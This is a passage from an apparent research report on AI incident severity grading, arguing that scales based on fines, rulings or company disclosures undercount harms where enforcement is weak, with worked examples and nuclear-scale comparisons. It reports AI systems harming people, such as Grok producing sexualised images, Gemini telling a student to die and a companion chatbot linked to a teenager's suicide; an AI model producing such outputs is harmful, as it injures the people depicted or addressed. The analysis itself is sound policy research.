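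Many of the fined services are overseas and have no British assets for bailiffs to seize. Some companies are registered in places where the corporate register requires little information. Ofcom can ask a court to block a service, but only while it is still breaking the rules. Failure to pay a fine isn't grounds for a block. Griffiths asks the committee to consider changing both limits.

Ofcom concentrated much of its early enforcement on small services with specific risks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the X case as open in October, with no provisional finding. A severity scale that required a fine for its top level would therefore have placed some of those small services above X in Britain. If the fine also had to be paid, only two providers would have remained at the top level. X is far more likely than the small services to have assets within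 Ofcom's reach, so a future fine against it would be easier to collect.

Staff numbers are a common measure of a regulator's capacity, but they don't show how often it acts. The CFPB still had about 60% of its staff after it had almost stopped bringing new cases, so an estimate of its response probability from staffing alone would have been far too high.

Some of the authorities that oversee AI are very new. The EU's AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to designate the market surveillance authorities that check AI systems on sale, and several missed the deadline. Even a designated authority may have few staff who can examine a model. The Act also requires each state to report to the Commission every two years on its authorities' funding and staffing, which should eventually allow official comparisons. Some countries outside the EU have no data protection authority, so people there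 may have no obvious place to complain about a harmful use of personal data.

An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December 2026. The kind of image that led to an investigation into X's risk assessment in January might in future lead to a case against the tool itself. Vergnolle doubts that more laws will solve the problem, because three of X's annual risk reports under existing rules never mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk.

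### Which harms reach a court within one country?

Two people harmed by AI under the same laws and regulators can have very different chances of getting a ruling, because some kinds of harm are harder to notice or sue over.

Grok's images on X were unusually visible because requests and results often appeared in public replies. The woman in the photograph, her friends and journalists could all see which system had made the image. If someone uses a private app instead, she may never find out that the image exists, and if she does, she may not be able to tell which tool made it. Joseph may not know about the model that flagged him either.

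The person harmed is often not the user. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 case in Almendralejo, Spain, in which students used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of their female classmates into nude images. The girls had never used the app. The paper notes that harmed children often can't seek a remedy themselves, so a parent or school has to decide whether to complain.

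Even when the victim is obvious, a case may not meet a legal threshold. Australia's online safety regulator assessed images of adults under its scheme for image-based abuse. It also looked at examples involving children, but those it had seen by early January did not meet the legal test for child sexual abuse material. This did not mean that the children were unharmed, but a grader who waited for a legal finding could record more about the adults than about the children.

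Diffuse harms are also difficult to bring to court. The University of Oxford argues that the threat of sexualised images discourages women from taking part online, including those who have not been targeted. Suppose 200,000 women stop posting photographs of themselves. Each has lost something, but a claimant in an American federal court has to show a concrete injury of their own, and few would sue over a picture they decided not to post. An attorney general can act on behalf of the public, as those of Virginia and Oregon did. But such a case depends on an elected official choosing to bring it, and the claim may concern misleading statements to consumers rather than the harm to women who stopped posting.

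Blame can also move from the company to the user. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while it faced lawsuits that blame the company. Malaysia's regulator said early on that it would investigate X users. A severity scale that counts only actions against an AI system's developer or operator could give the same grade to an incident that ends with a user in prison and one that nobody pursued.

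Some cases that start in the legal system disappear from public view because many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case and usually doesn't publish the decision. These terms mostly affect people who signed up. If a stranger uses Grok to undress a woman in a photo, she may never have accepted xAI's terms, so she may be freer to go to court than a user harmed by a chatbot.

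Other cases settle before a court rules. Jiao and colleagues describe a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a companion chatbot from Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot caused his death. A scale that relies on rulings against companies would rate a death that ended in a settlement below a minor breach that went to judgment. Companies also have most reason to settle privately when the facts look worst for them.

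A company can also avoid a finding by fixing a problem. Ofcom discovered that unverified accounts could reach some age-restricted pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. After X fixed it, Ofcom stopped pursuing that part of its investigation without deciding whether X had broken its duties. The fix protects children from then on but doesn't undo their earlier exposure.

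### Missing incidents and incidents graded too low

Everything above concerns how a grader would treat an incident that is already in a database. Many incidents never get that far.

Let N be the number of severe harms in a country, c the chance that a database records each one, and g the chance that a recorded harm is graded severe. The database will then contain about N × c × g incidents graded severe. In this invented example, two countries have the same amount of harm.

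| | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harms (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of entering the database (c) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a severe grade under a response criterion (g) | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Severe incidents counted | 200 | 5 |
| Count if every recorded harm gets the right grade | 500 | 100 |

Grading by harm shrinks the gap from fortyfold to fivefold. The rest comes from missing incidents, and only more complete collection can close it.

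Jiao and colleagues list uneven geographic coverage among the well-known limits of incident data, but there is much less evidence on how uneven it is. The AI Incident Database depends on outside reporting, and Paeth and colleagues counted more than 3,000 third-party reports behind its 750-odd incidents. Language probably matters too, since an editor who searches in English will find a Nigerian story more easily if it was published in English than if it appeared only in Hausa. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa all have large English-language media, which may be one reason their part in the Grok case is visible at all. To measure the skew, researchers could collect AI incidents from local-language newspapers and court lists in several countries, then check what share of them each database contains.

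Incident counts vary considerably with the choice of database. Jiao and colleagues assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The databases define and divide incidents differently, and the researchers' selection rules also affected the totals, so the OECD didn't necessarily find 24 times as many separate harms as the AI Incident Database. For 112 of the 1,331 incidents, reports didn't say enough to assign a type of harm to the individual child, so being in a database doesn't guarantee that anyone can grade the incident.

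Institutional response can create entries as well as raise their grades. The OECD monitor's entry *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reports what xAI's parent company disclosed to investors about lawsuits and investigations over the images. The disclosure itself produced no new explicit images. If researchers count such entries as new harms, countries with active courts and financial regulators will show more incidents (higher c) and higher grades (higher g) for the same events.

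When a system is used worldwide, official action in one country can partly help victims in countries where nobody acts. The AI Incident Database has a single main record for the Grok images, so a grader who used the strongest official action anywhere would give a high grade to an incident that includes Nigerian women, because prosecutors in Paris acted. This would not help Joseph, because no foreign authority has a reason to investigate a version of a model that only one country's benefits office uses. The distortion from weak enforcement is therefore likely to be greatest for AI systems that governments and firms build or adapt for use in one country, which also attract less international press attention than Grok does.

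## How do uneven severity grades change AI risk priorities?

If a scale grades Joseph's eviction too low, the error matters once somebody acts on the grade. Regulators can use grades to choose which AI systems to inspect, companies can use them to decide which incidents to report to their directors, and governments can use them to divide money between risks. These decision-makers rarely reread the incidents, so any mistakes in the grades usually affect their decisions.

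### From a grade to a decision

Uneven severity grades change priorities most simply through dashboards. A dashboard shows how many incidents reached each severity level, often by year or type of harm, so any under-counting appears directly in the chart.

An escalation threshold turns a grade into a yes-or-no decision. The flowchart that Gomez and colleagues tested has a severity criterion of level 4 or above. If a criterion about institutional response kept an incident at level 2, the incident would not meet that threshold, even if many people had lost their homes.

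Grades affect risk rankings more gradually. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international risk management standard ISO 31000 advises ranking risks by likelihood multiplied by impact, then dividing effort in proportion to expected harm. Suppose an organisation gives severe incidents 20 points and minor ones 2, and all the incidents from one risk are severe. If the organisation grades half of them as minor because of a response criterion, the average falls from 20 points to 11, and the risk's weight in the division of effort falls by 45%.

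Companies listed in the United States also have to tell investors about their main risks. They choose these risks using a legal test rather than a severity scale, but the test has a lot in common with a response criterion.

### Two measures built from ordered grades

Because severity levels only have an order, researchers have looked for ways to compare kinds of harm without treating the levels as quantities. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, propose a score called AIH. For each kind of harm, they plot the share of cases at or below each level along the horizontal axis, and the level divided by the number of levels, M, up the vertical axis. AIH is the area under the curve. If straight lines join the points, the area works out as:

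AIH = (average level − ½) / M

On a five-level scale, a harm scores 0.1 if all its cases are at level 1 and 0.9 if all are at level 5.

The score treats every step between levels as the same size, because its formula is a rescaled average of the level numbers. Vei and colleagues, however, say the score depends only on the order of the levels.

Vei and colleagues tried AIH on 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. The annotations had no severity grades, so the researchers ranked the groups affected instead, from artists (1) through workers (5) and vulnerable groups (7) to the general public (9). Under this ordering, a worker's death counts for less than a misleading advert that affects the general public. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51. The ordering was only an illustration, and other orderings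 could put political and economic harms anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86. The researchers nonetheless recommend that regulators and policymakers give priority to high-scoring harms.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* applies AIH to actual severity grades, using the MIT tracker's 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. It also adds measures of concentration. For each kind of harm, the researchers count the incidents at each of the five positive levels, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They then measure how unequal the five counts are, much as the Gini coefficient measures how unequally a country shares out its income. (A Lorenz zonoid is a geometric shape that represents this inequality in several dimensions at once.) One of their measures, the relative distance-Gini, is:

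R = (1 / 2dn²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ √( Σₛ (aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ)² / āₛ² )

Here n is the number of levels (5), d is the number of ratings (3), aᵢₛ is the number of incidents at level i on rating s, and āₛ is the average count per level on that rating. The formula compares every pair of levels but doesn't account for which level is worse. R would be 0.462 whether all the incidents were at level 1 on all three ratings or all at level 5.

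| Kind of harm | Concentration (R) | AIH for direct harm |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| Infrastructure | 0.459 | 0.251 |
| Property | 0.450 | 0.260 |
| Physical | 0.438 | 0.273 |
| Democracy | 0.420 | 0.274 |
| Financial | 0.391 | 0.306 |
| Differential treatment | 0.387 | 0.305 |
| Privacy | 0.378 | 0.311 |
| Civil rights | 0.370 | 0.316 |
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |

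Environmental harm is the most concentrated because nearly all the incidents are graded 1 for it, the lowest positive grade on the tracker's 0-to-5 scale. Most of these incidents probably had nothing to do with the environment. The AIH figures confirm the concentration; a harm graded 1 in every incident would have an AIH of exactly 0.25.

The table runs from the lowest average direct grade at the top to the highest at the bottom, with only financial harm and differential treatment out of order. The paper warns that high concentration doesn't by itself mean that a harm is more severe, common or important. But it suggests that the five most concentrated harms, which also have the lowest average direct grades, may deserve closer examination when people set priorities.

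A harm with a low average grade can still be important. Physical harm has a low average grade because most AI incidents injure nobody, but one 2018 incident involving airline passengers and crew has a direct physical grade of 4. To estimate the amount of harm, an analyst needs to know how many people each incident affected and how badly, which neither measure includes.

### How a biased grade passes through

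Both measures take the grades as given. In this invented example, 100 wrongful benefit decisions and 100 data breaches all belong at level 2 or level 4 of a five-level scale. A response criterion puts incidents that drew official action at level 4 and the rest at level 2. For simplicity, the direct, indirect and inferred ratings are the same.

| | Benefit decisions | Data breaches |
|---|---|---|
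| Incidents that belong at level 4 | 40 | 20 |
| Chance that one of these draws an official action | 5% | 80% |
| Incidents graded level 4 | 2 | 16 |
| AIH with correct grades | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| AIH with the response criterion | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Concentration with correct grades | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Concentration with the response criterion | 0.46 | 0.42 |

With correct grades, AIH ranks benefit decisions above breaches. The response criterion moves them below breaches because it misses 38 of the 40 severe benefit decisions but only 4 of the 20 severe breaches. It also moves benefit decisions above breaches in the concentration ranking, because they cluster at level 2 and so become more concentrated.

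Vei and colleagues tested how stable their rankings were by randomly swapping neighbouring groups in the severity order up to five times. The new rankings had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the original, so small disagreements about the order made little difference. That test wouldn't detect the effect of a response criterion, which lowers grades instead of shifting them randomly, and lowers them more for some kinds of harm than for others.

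### What companies tell investors

Companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, must disclose "material" risks, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Harm to people outside the company qualifies only if it could cost the company money, for example through a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined which AI harms companies disclose to investors under this test.

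The researchers collected 9,001 incidents recorded between 2016 and September 2026 in three databases, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used AI systems involved in incidents. They used language models to sort the incidents, and the passages about AI in the filings, into the same 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's classifications were close to a human coder's. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare an annual filing that was in force before the incident with a regular filing the same company made afterwards. A filing matched an incident if it warned about that type of risk in general, even if it didn't mention the incident.

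| Where the incident's risk type appeared | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings disclosed the risk types of 67% of system failures, in which an AI system malfunctioned, gave false information or came under attack. They disclosed the risk types of only 2% of "social system harms", which cover damage to the shared information environment, large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and concentration of power. For 165 of the 169 social system harms, the risk type did not appear in filings before or after the incident.

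In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned in its filings of "harmful content" from AI. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, threatening their income and press freedom. Alphabet didn't disclose that type of risk in its filings before or after the changes.

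Companies that disclose a type of risk rarely say that it has happened. They reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents to 21 US-listed companies and sorted what the companies disclosed over the next 12 months into four tiers. The top tier is disclosure of the incident itself, and the second is disclosure of a directly related legal consequence. The distinction is useful because a company can tell investors about a lawsuit while saying little about the harm behind it.

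The materiality test resembles a response criterion because a harm enters the record through its consequences for the company. The supplier in Marta's country might tell investors about the fine if it were large enough to matter to them, but nobody has given the supplier in Joseph's country a reason to mention his eviction. Unlike a response criterion, the materiality test also covers future consequences, so a likely lawsuit can be enough for a harm to be recorded.

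The study's percentages measure disclosure, not how severe the incidents were. A filing that warns about inaccurate chatbot answers could refer to either a bad recipe or fatal medical advice.

Disclosure can still affect what companies do. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also suggest that managers may start to monitor a risk once it appears in their company's filings. If so, companies may pay less attention to the risks they leave out.

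### Does accountability explain the gap?

Allmendinger and colleagues think filings cover a harm mainly when somebody can hold the company accountable for it. A person whose data leaks can complain or sue, but no individual has an obvious claim when disinformation damages public debate.

Their checks make it unlikely that the gap is due to chance. When they randomly shuffled risk types among each company's incidents within a year, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. The gap also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had disclosed the risk in advance for 66% of its system failures and Microsoft for 60%, but neither had done so for any of its social system harms.

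The size of the gap depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks:

| How they matched incidents to filings | System failures with no disclosure | Social system harms with no disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| By 24 risk types | 33% | 98% |
| By 7 broad domains | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm counts | 20% | 33% |

The 2% figure depends heavily on the categories, since the gap shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25 with the broad domains and 13 with the loosest match. There is still good reason to prefer the finer match, because the broad domains would count a warning about wrong chatbot answers as a warning about damage to public debate.

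The timing of disclosures also fits the accountability explanation poorly. If pressure from victims and regulators drove disclosure, one might expect companies to add a risk after an incident of their own. Companies began to disclose a new type of risk 972 times, and only 6% of these disclosures followed such an incident within the previous 12 months. Of the same 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Companies seem to have responded to general ideas about what might go wrong with AI. This doesn't rule out accountability, since a risk can be material before it has caused a company any harm.

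Incidents of discrimination and toxic content that affected groups or society raise a similar doubt. Before 2024, 85% of them had no disclosure before or after the incident, compared with 3% since then. New European laws took effect around that time, but it is hard to believe that victims' ability to hold companies to account changed that much so quickly.

Some exceptions fit the explanation better than others. No disclosure was made for 42% of fraud incidents, although fraud might seem an obvious business risk. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that US law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so the victims bear most of the cost. It is harder to explain why Amazon had disclosed the risk in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for only 12 of its 72. In one Amazon case from 2018, a warehouse machine punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24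 workers went to hospital. Injured employees are identifiable and can seek compensation, so accountability alone would predict some disclosure.

The researchers suggest that one accident is too small to matter to investors in such a large company. If so, disclosure depends on the harm relative to the company's size, and a small company would be more likely to report the same accident in its filings.

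The study doesn't record what incidents cost the companies. An undisclosed harm may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have paid for it without telling investors. Linking the incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices, as Allmendinger and colleagues propose, would help distinguish these possibilities. The accountability explanation is plausible, but so far the evidence for it is mostly that it fits the pattern. The sample is also selective, because 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the SEC.

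Allmendinger and colleagues propose that authorities use measures such as fines to make more harms financially material. This could bring neglected harms into company filings, but it would also tie the filings more closely to enforcement. If French authorities fined a company and Nigerian ones didn't, investors might learn only about the harm in France. Another option, "double materiality", avoids this by requiring companies to disclose harm to other people even when it costs the company nothing. European sustainability reporting already works this way, but none of its ten topics is specifically about AI.

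### A ranking by expert judgement

The study by Saeri and colleagues ranks risks without using recorded responses or grades. If organisations and governments took no further AI-specific measures, its experts expected these five to do the most severe harm from 2025 to 2030:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as an AI race | 3.49 | 16.6% |
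| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are so close that the order within the five means little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Saeri and colleagues say that such a chance would be intolerable under many risk frameworks and would probably trigger mandatory measures. But they use 10% only as a reference point, because small changes in the severity scale's wording could move a risk across it. The 95% interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so its place above 10% is uncertain.

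Allmendinger and colleagues used the same 24 risk types, so the experts' worries can be compared with the companies' filings. When asked for the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% of the experts chose power centralisation, 22.1% chose disinformation and surveillance, and 21.6% chose the loss of a shared sense of reality. All three were among the five most common answers, and they are the three social system harms that companies almost never disclose. A government that based its priorities on filings would probably have ranked them near the bottom. The experts were forecasting, while the filings concern risks to investors, so the comparison can't show which list is closer to the truth.

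Expert panels have gaps too. Of the 211 experts whose region the study lists, 167 were from North America or Europe, 3 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 2 from Africa. Most of the panel may know little about how a benefits model fails in a country like Joseph's, especially if they learn about incidents from the same databases and newspapers that miss such failures. The experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do.

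### When money follows recorded cases

Priorities can also change the records that people use to set them. In the invented two-country example, Country A records 50 of its 1,000 severe harms, and Country B records 6 of its 4,000. Suppose an international fund pays for enforcement in both countries. It starts with equal budgets, then divides the same total each year in proportion to the previous year's recorded cases. Suppose also that each country's response probability is proportional to its budget, and that the number of harms in each country stays the same.

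| Year | A's share of the budget | Cases recorded in A | Cases recorded in B | A's share of recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 6 | 89% |
| 2 | 89% | 89 | 1.3 | 99% |
| 3 | 99% | 99 | 0.2 | 99.8% |

B still has 80% of the severe harms, but its third-year budget would yield about one recorded case every six years. The fund's managers could cite these figures as proof that they were right to concentrate on A.

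Real budgets don't follow records this closely. The CFPB, for example, lost staff despite receiving a record number of complaints. Enforcement may also prevent harm. If A's better-funded authorities reduced harm there enough to lower the recorded count, some of the money would return to B.

Diminishing returns would slow the loop without changing the result much. If the response probability rose only with the square root of the budget, A's share of recorded cases would still settle at about 99%. Guaranteeing each country at least a quarter of the budget would help B a little more. A's share would stop rising at 96%, but B would record only 3 of its 4,000 severe harms.

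To break the loop, the fund would have to allocate the money using something other than recorded cases. If a survey or an audit of benefit payments estimated the harms correctly, B would receive 80% of the budget. Even then, B would record about 10 cases and A 20, so the fund would have to keep paying for surveys or audits. If it went back to recorded cases, most of the money would return to A.

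## How can a scale record official action without treating it as harm?

A database can record the fine in Marta's case without raising the grade if the fine has its own field. Among the features of a reporting system, Wei and Heim already separate how far a harm materialised from what the body that received the report did next. The same separation can work within a single incident record.

### A record with separate fields

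In this invented version of the two records, only the first four fields decide the severity grade.

| Field | Marta | Joseph |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | At least 1 household | At least 1 household |
| Depth | Lost income and home | Lost income and home |
| Duration | Eight months without payments | Eight months without payments |
| Reversibility | Office can repay the money; home probably gone | Office can repay the money; home probably gone |
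| Confidence in the facts | High: payment records | Medium: interview and eviction notice |
| Official action and its stage | Fine, open to appeal | None known at last check, 1 December |
| Enforcement capacity | Authority can demand logs and often does | Authority has similar powers but three investigators |

"None known" needs a date because an authority may act later.

Some official acts are themselves harms. If police arrest the wrong person after a false facial recognition match, the arrest belongs in the harm fields, and a later fine against the police force belongs in the official action field. A response can also change the harm. If an authority orders the benefits office to repay Marta, her loss shrinks only once the money arrives. The CFPB's refund order, for example, didn't help Navy Federal's members.

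Confidence has its own field so that doubt about the facts doesn't lower the severity grade, as it can in Singh's scoring formula.

The enforcement capacity field helps readers judge how much to infer from the absence of official action. An editor could fill it in once a year for each country and type of AI system. Staff numbers alone would mislead, as they did for the CFPB. It would be more useful to record whether the authority has powers over that type of system and how many complaints about such systems led to a published action in the past year.

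If editors raised every grade in countries with weak enforcement to compensate, they would put a guess about institutions back into the grade and overstate the severity of minor incidents.

### Why "unknown" needs its own entry

Nuclear safety officials have a practical way to grade an event before they know how bad it was. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels, from "anomaly" to "major accident", and a Level 0 for events without safety significance. Raters check an event against three sets of criteria and use the highest result. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) manages the scale. IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) applies the criteria to the first days of the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011:

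| Criteria | What officials knew | Possible levels |
|---|---|---|
| People and the environment | Nothing about the size of the release | 0 to 7 |
| Barriers and controls at the plant | Nothing certain about a core melt | 0 to 5 |
| Remaining safety provisions | Cooling had failed | 3 |
| Overall | | 3 to 7 |

The guidance suggests telling the public that such an event is "at least Level 3". If the raters had entered 0 for the release because they had no measurement, they would have treated missing data as a favorable result.

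AI incident records can give a minimum when the total number of people affected is unknown. If a newspaper reports that a model wrongly flagged one person and nobody has counted the others, the entry for people affected should be "at least 1".

A dashboard can then show the uncertainty as a range. Suppose a database has 100 incidents, of which 12 are definitely severe (level 4 or above), 58 are definitely not, and 30 could be either. The dashboard should show 12 to 42 severe incidents. If an editor enters "negligible" for all 30, the total will be 12, which looks precise, and the error will be largest where the fewest people investigate.

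Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. This rule would exclude a range of 50 to 6,000 victims, because the upper figure is 120 times the lower one. They consider the lack of an estimate a finding, since it shows where better data is needed.

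### One incident before and after a ruling

A ruling can contain new facts about harm, and those facts may change the grade. The ruling itself shouldn't. Here is how Marta's incident might develop if the database treats everyone the model flagged as part of one incident:

| What the grader learns | Severity grade | Official action field |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper reports Marta's eviction | First grade, for at least one household | None known |
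| The authority opens an investigation | No change | Investigation open |
| Investigators find 40,000 other people whose payments wrongly stopped | Rises | Investigation open |
| The authority fines the supplier | No change | Fine |
| A court cancels the fine because of a procedural mistake | No change | Fine cancelled |
| The benefits office repays most of the money | May fall, as the loss is partly reversed | Fine cancelled; repayment under way |

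An investigation can also lower the grade, for example if the payment records show that most people's money stopped for only two days.

The Fukushima rating went through a similar revision. On 18 March 2011, Japanese authorities rated the damage at each of three reactors at Level 5. IAEA (2011) reported that on 12 April the authorities replaced those ratings with a single provisional Level 7, after estimating that the plant had released about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. They justified the new rating by the size of the release, not by the new evacuation areas more than 20 kilometres from the plant that the government had announced on 11 April.

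The authorities had also started to treat the three reactors as one event. Grouping of this kind raises a problem for AI records. Suppose a court hears 40,000 benefit claims together, so an editor records one large incident, while 40,000 similar losses in Joseph's country are spread across a few small records. The court's decision to combine the claims would then affect the grade. To prevent this, a database needs a grouping rule that doesn't depend on litigation, such as one incident per model and organisation.

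The IAEA guidance asks officials who revise a rating to say whether the accident developed further, new information about it arrived, or somebody refined an earlier estimate. An AI database could require editors to choose one of those reasons whenever they change a severity grade, which would rule out changing a grade only because a regulator issued a fine.

### "Would need a response" or "drew a response"

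INES mentions protective measures such as evacuation in its descriptions of severe accidents. IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) nevertheless bars raters from basing the level on the extent of the emergency response, because countries plan differently and officials sometimes take precautions that the release doesn't justify. For large releases, the level depends on the amount of radioactive material, which raters convert to an equivalent amount of iodine-131 and measure in terabecquerels (TBq), a unit of radioactivity.

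| Level | Approximate release (TBq of iodine-131) | Protective action the manual expects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tens to 500 | Probably none except local food controls |
| 5 | 500 to 5,000 | Probably some, such as local sheltering or evacuation |
| 6 | 5,000 to 50,000 | Very likely sheltering and evacuation |
| 7 | Over 50,000 | Very likely sheltering and evacuation |

If two reactors each release 1,000 TBq, both accidents are Level 5, even if one government evacuates a city and the other does nothing. The last column helps readers picture the accident but doesn't decide its level.

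One of the manual's worked examples applies the same principle to a smaller accident. Two people took a radioactive source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open, and friends and relatives took home glowing fragments. Eight people developed acute radiation syndrome, four people died, and officials evacuated several sites. The evacuations don't count toward the rating. The release was too small for even Level 4, but one death from radiation is enough for Level 4, and four deaths raise the rating to Level 5.

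Summaries of the scale are less careful. A table in *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, from India's nuclear regulator, AERB, describes Level 6 as "likely to require" planned countermeasures and Level 7 as "requiring" them. Someone who had only this table might assign a level by checking whether an evacuation took place. AI severity scales often consist only of such a table, so a "would need" criterion in one of them isn't tied to any measurement.

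Here are three ways to write the same criterion for an AI scale:

| Drew a response | Would need a response | Describes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator ordered the system's withdrawal | Preventing further serious loss would require withdrawal | The system wrongly cuts off about 200 households a month |
| The patient spent a night in hospital | The injury would need hospital care | Without treatment, the injury threatens life or lasting disability |
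| A court found discrimination | The pattern would warrant an inquiry | The system refuses eligible applicants from one group three times as often as others |

With the second column's wording, a grader doesn't have to wait for an institution to act, but still has to decide how likely the need is and whose standards define it. The third column's wording avoids most of that judgement but requires figures that may be unavailable. A scale could use the third column's wording wherever possible and keep the second's as an illustration, as INES does.

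INES bases its upper levels on the size of the radioactive release, because a quick evacuation can keep people's doses low after a very serious accident, and a rating based on doses would hide how serious it was. A harm scale should instead give a lower rating when protection works. If a bank's model blocks 10,000 accounts and staff restore them within an hour, the customers suffered little, even though the failure was large. An AI incident record could list potential harm in a separate field so that near disasters are still documented.

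The lower levels of INES also depend partly on national law. A worker's exposure reaches Level 2 if it exceeds the country's legal annual dose limit, so a dose of 30 millisieverts would meet that criterion where the limit is 20 but not where it is 50. The IAEA manual warns against using ratings to compare countries' safety, partly because countries report minor events differently and severe events are rare.

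### Grading harm to rights without a ruling

Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, argue that interference with rights is a spectrum from ordinary social contact to outright violation, and that people can measure where a case falls on it. Lawyers usually ask only whether a right was violated. Assessments usually consider the interference's intensity, consequences and duration. Malgieri and Santos object that many assessment methods rely on words such as "gravity" and "magnitude", which are only other names for severity. They want specific parameters, including effects on individuals, groups and society.

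The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a global standard for companies, use simpler criteria. The UN's guide to them, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), explains that the severity of an impact depends on its scale (how grave it is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediable character (how far it is beyond repair). Companies are supposed to use these criteria to decide which problems to deal with first, and the criteria would be of little use if a company had to wait for a court judgment before applying them.

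The criteria work on three cases with very different legal histories:

| Case | Scale | Scope | Can anyone repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph's eviction | High: loss of income and home | At least one household | The income, but perhaps not the home |
| Face scans in South Wales | Low: software deleted most faces almost immediately | Perhaps 500,000 scans | Little to repair in most cases |
| Shaun Thompson's stop in London | Moderate: questioning and a threat of arrest | One person | The stop ended, but any lasting distress is unknown |

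Nobody ruled on Joseph's case, Bridges won on appeal and Thompson lost in the High Court, but these outcomes don't affect the entries. The criteria don't determine whether half a million slight intrusions are worse than one eviction. BSR's *A Human Rights Based Approach to Impact Assessment* acknowledges that human rights assessments are more qualitative than quantitative. It is therefore better to publish the three judgements separately than to combine them into one number whose weights readers can't see.

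### Would graders replace courts?

Someone could object that a database editor should not decide whether a company violated human rights. Courts hear both sides, can demand evidence and have to give reasons. A database that announced violations based on newspaper articles would be unfair to the accused and might also mislead the public.

The objection applies to a scale that asks graders to find violations, but a grader can describe what happened to a person without deciding whether it was lawful. Prison is a serious interference with liberty even when a fair court has imposed it on a guilty person. Whether an interference was justified and who should be held liable for it are separate questions. Malgieri and Santos leave courts to decide afterwards whether an infringement took place and whether somebody can bring a claim over it. An editor can write that Joseph lost eight months' income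 and had no chance to appeal, and leave a judge to decide whether this violated his right to social security.

Sometimes the harm depends on a legal question. If Joseph wasn't entitled to the benefit, he didn't wrongly lose eight months of it, although losing his home was still bad for him. Discrimination can be hard to establish without knowing whether an employer had a legitimate reason for treating two groups differently. In such cases the grader can give a conditional grade, such as level 4 if the allegation is true, with low confidence that it is. When a court settles the facts, the editor should update both entries.

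This approach still relies on human judgement. Malgieri and Santos accept that assessments of rights require experts, but point out that those experts have little solid guidance. Two graders may disagree about how bad it is to be wrongly questioned by police. If they publish their reasons, readers can at least see the disagreement, which a single entry of "no ruling" would hide.

### Estimating the harms that are missing

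Better records can't add the incidents that never reached a database. Researchers can estimate what is missing in several ways, but each needs data that is scarce for AI.

A survey can count harm to people who never complained, but only if they know what happened and remember it accurately. Joseph, for example, may not know that a model flagged him. Surveys also measure rare harms poorly. If a harm affects 1 adult in 10,000 each year, a survey of 5,000 adults will include an average of 0.5 victims. If 0.5% of respondents wrongly blame an AI system for something, the survey will also count 25 people who weren't victims. Surveying everyone whose benefits stopped and checking their answers against the office's records would work better. This is close to the active surveillance that drug regulators use.

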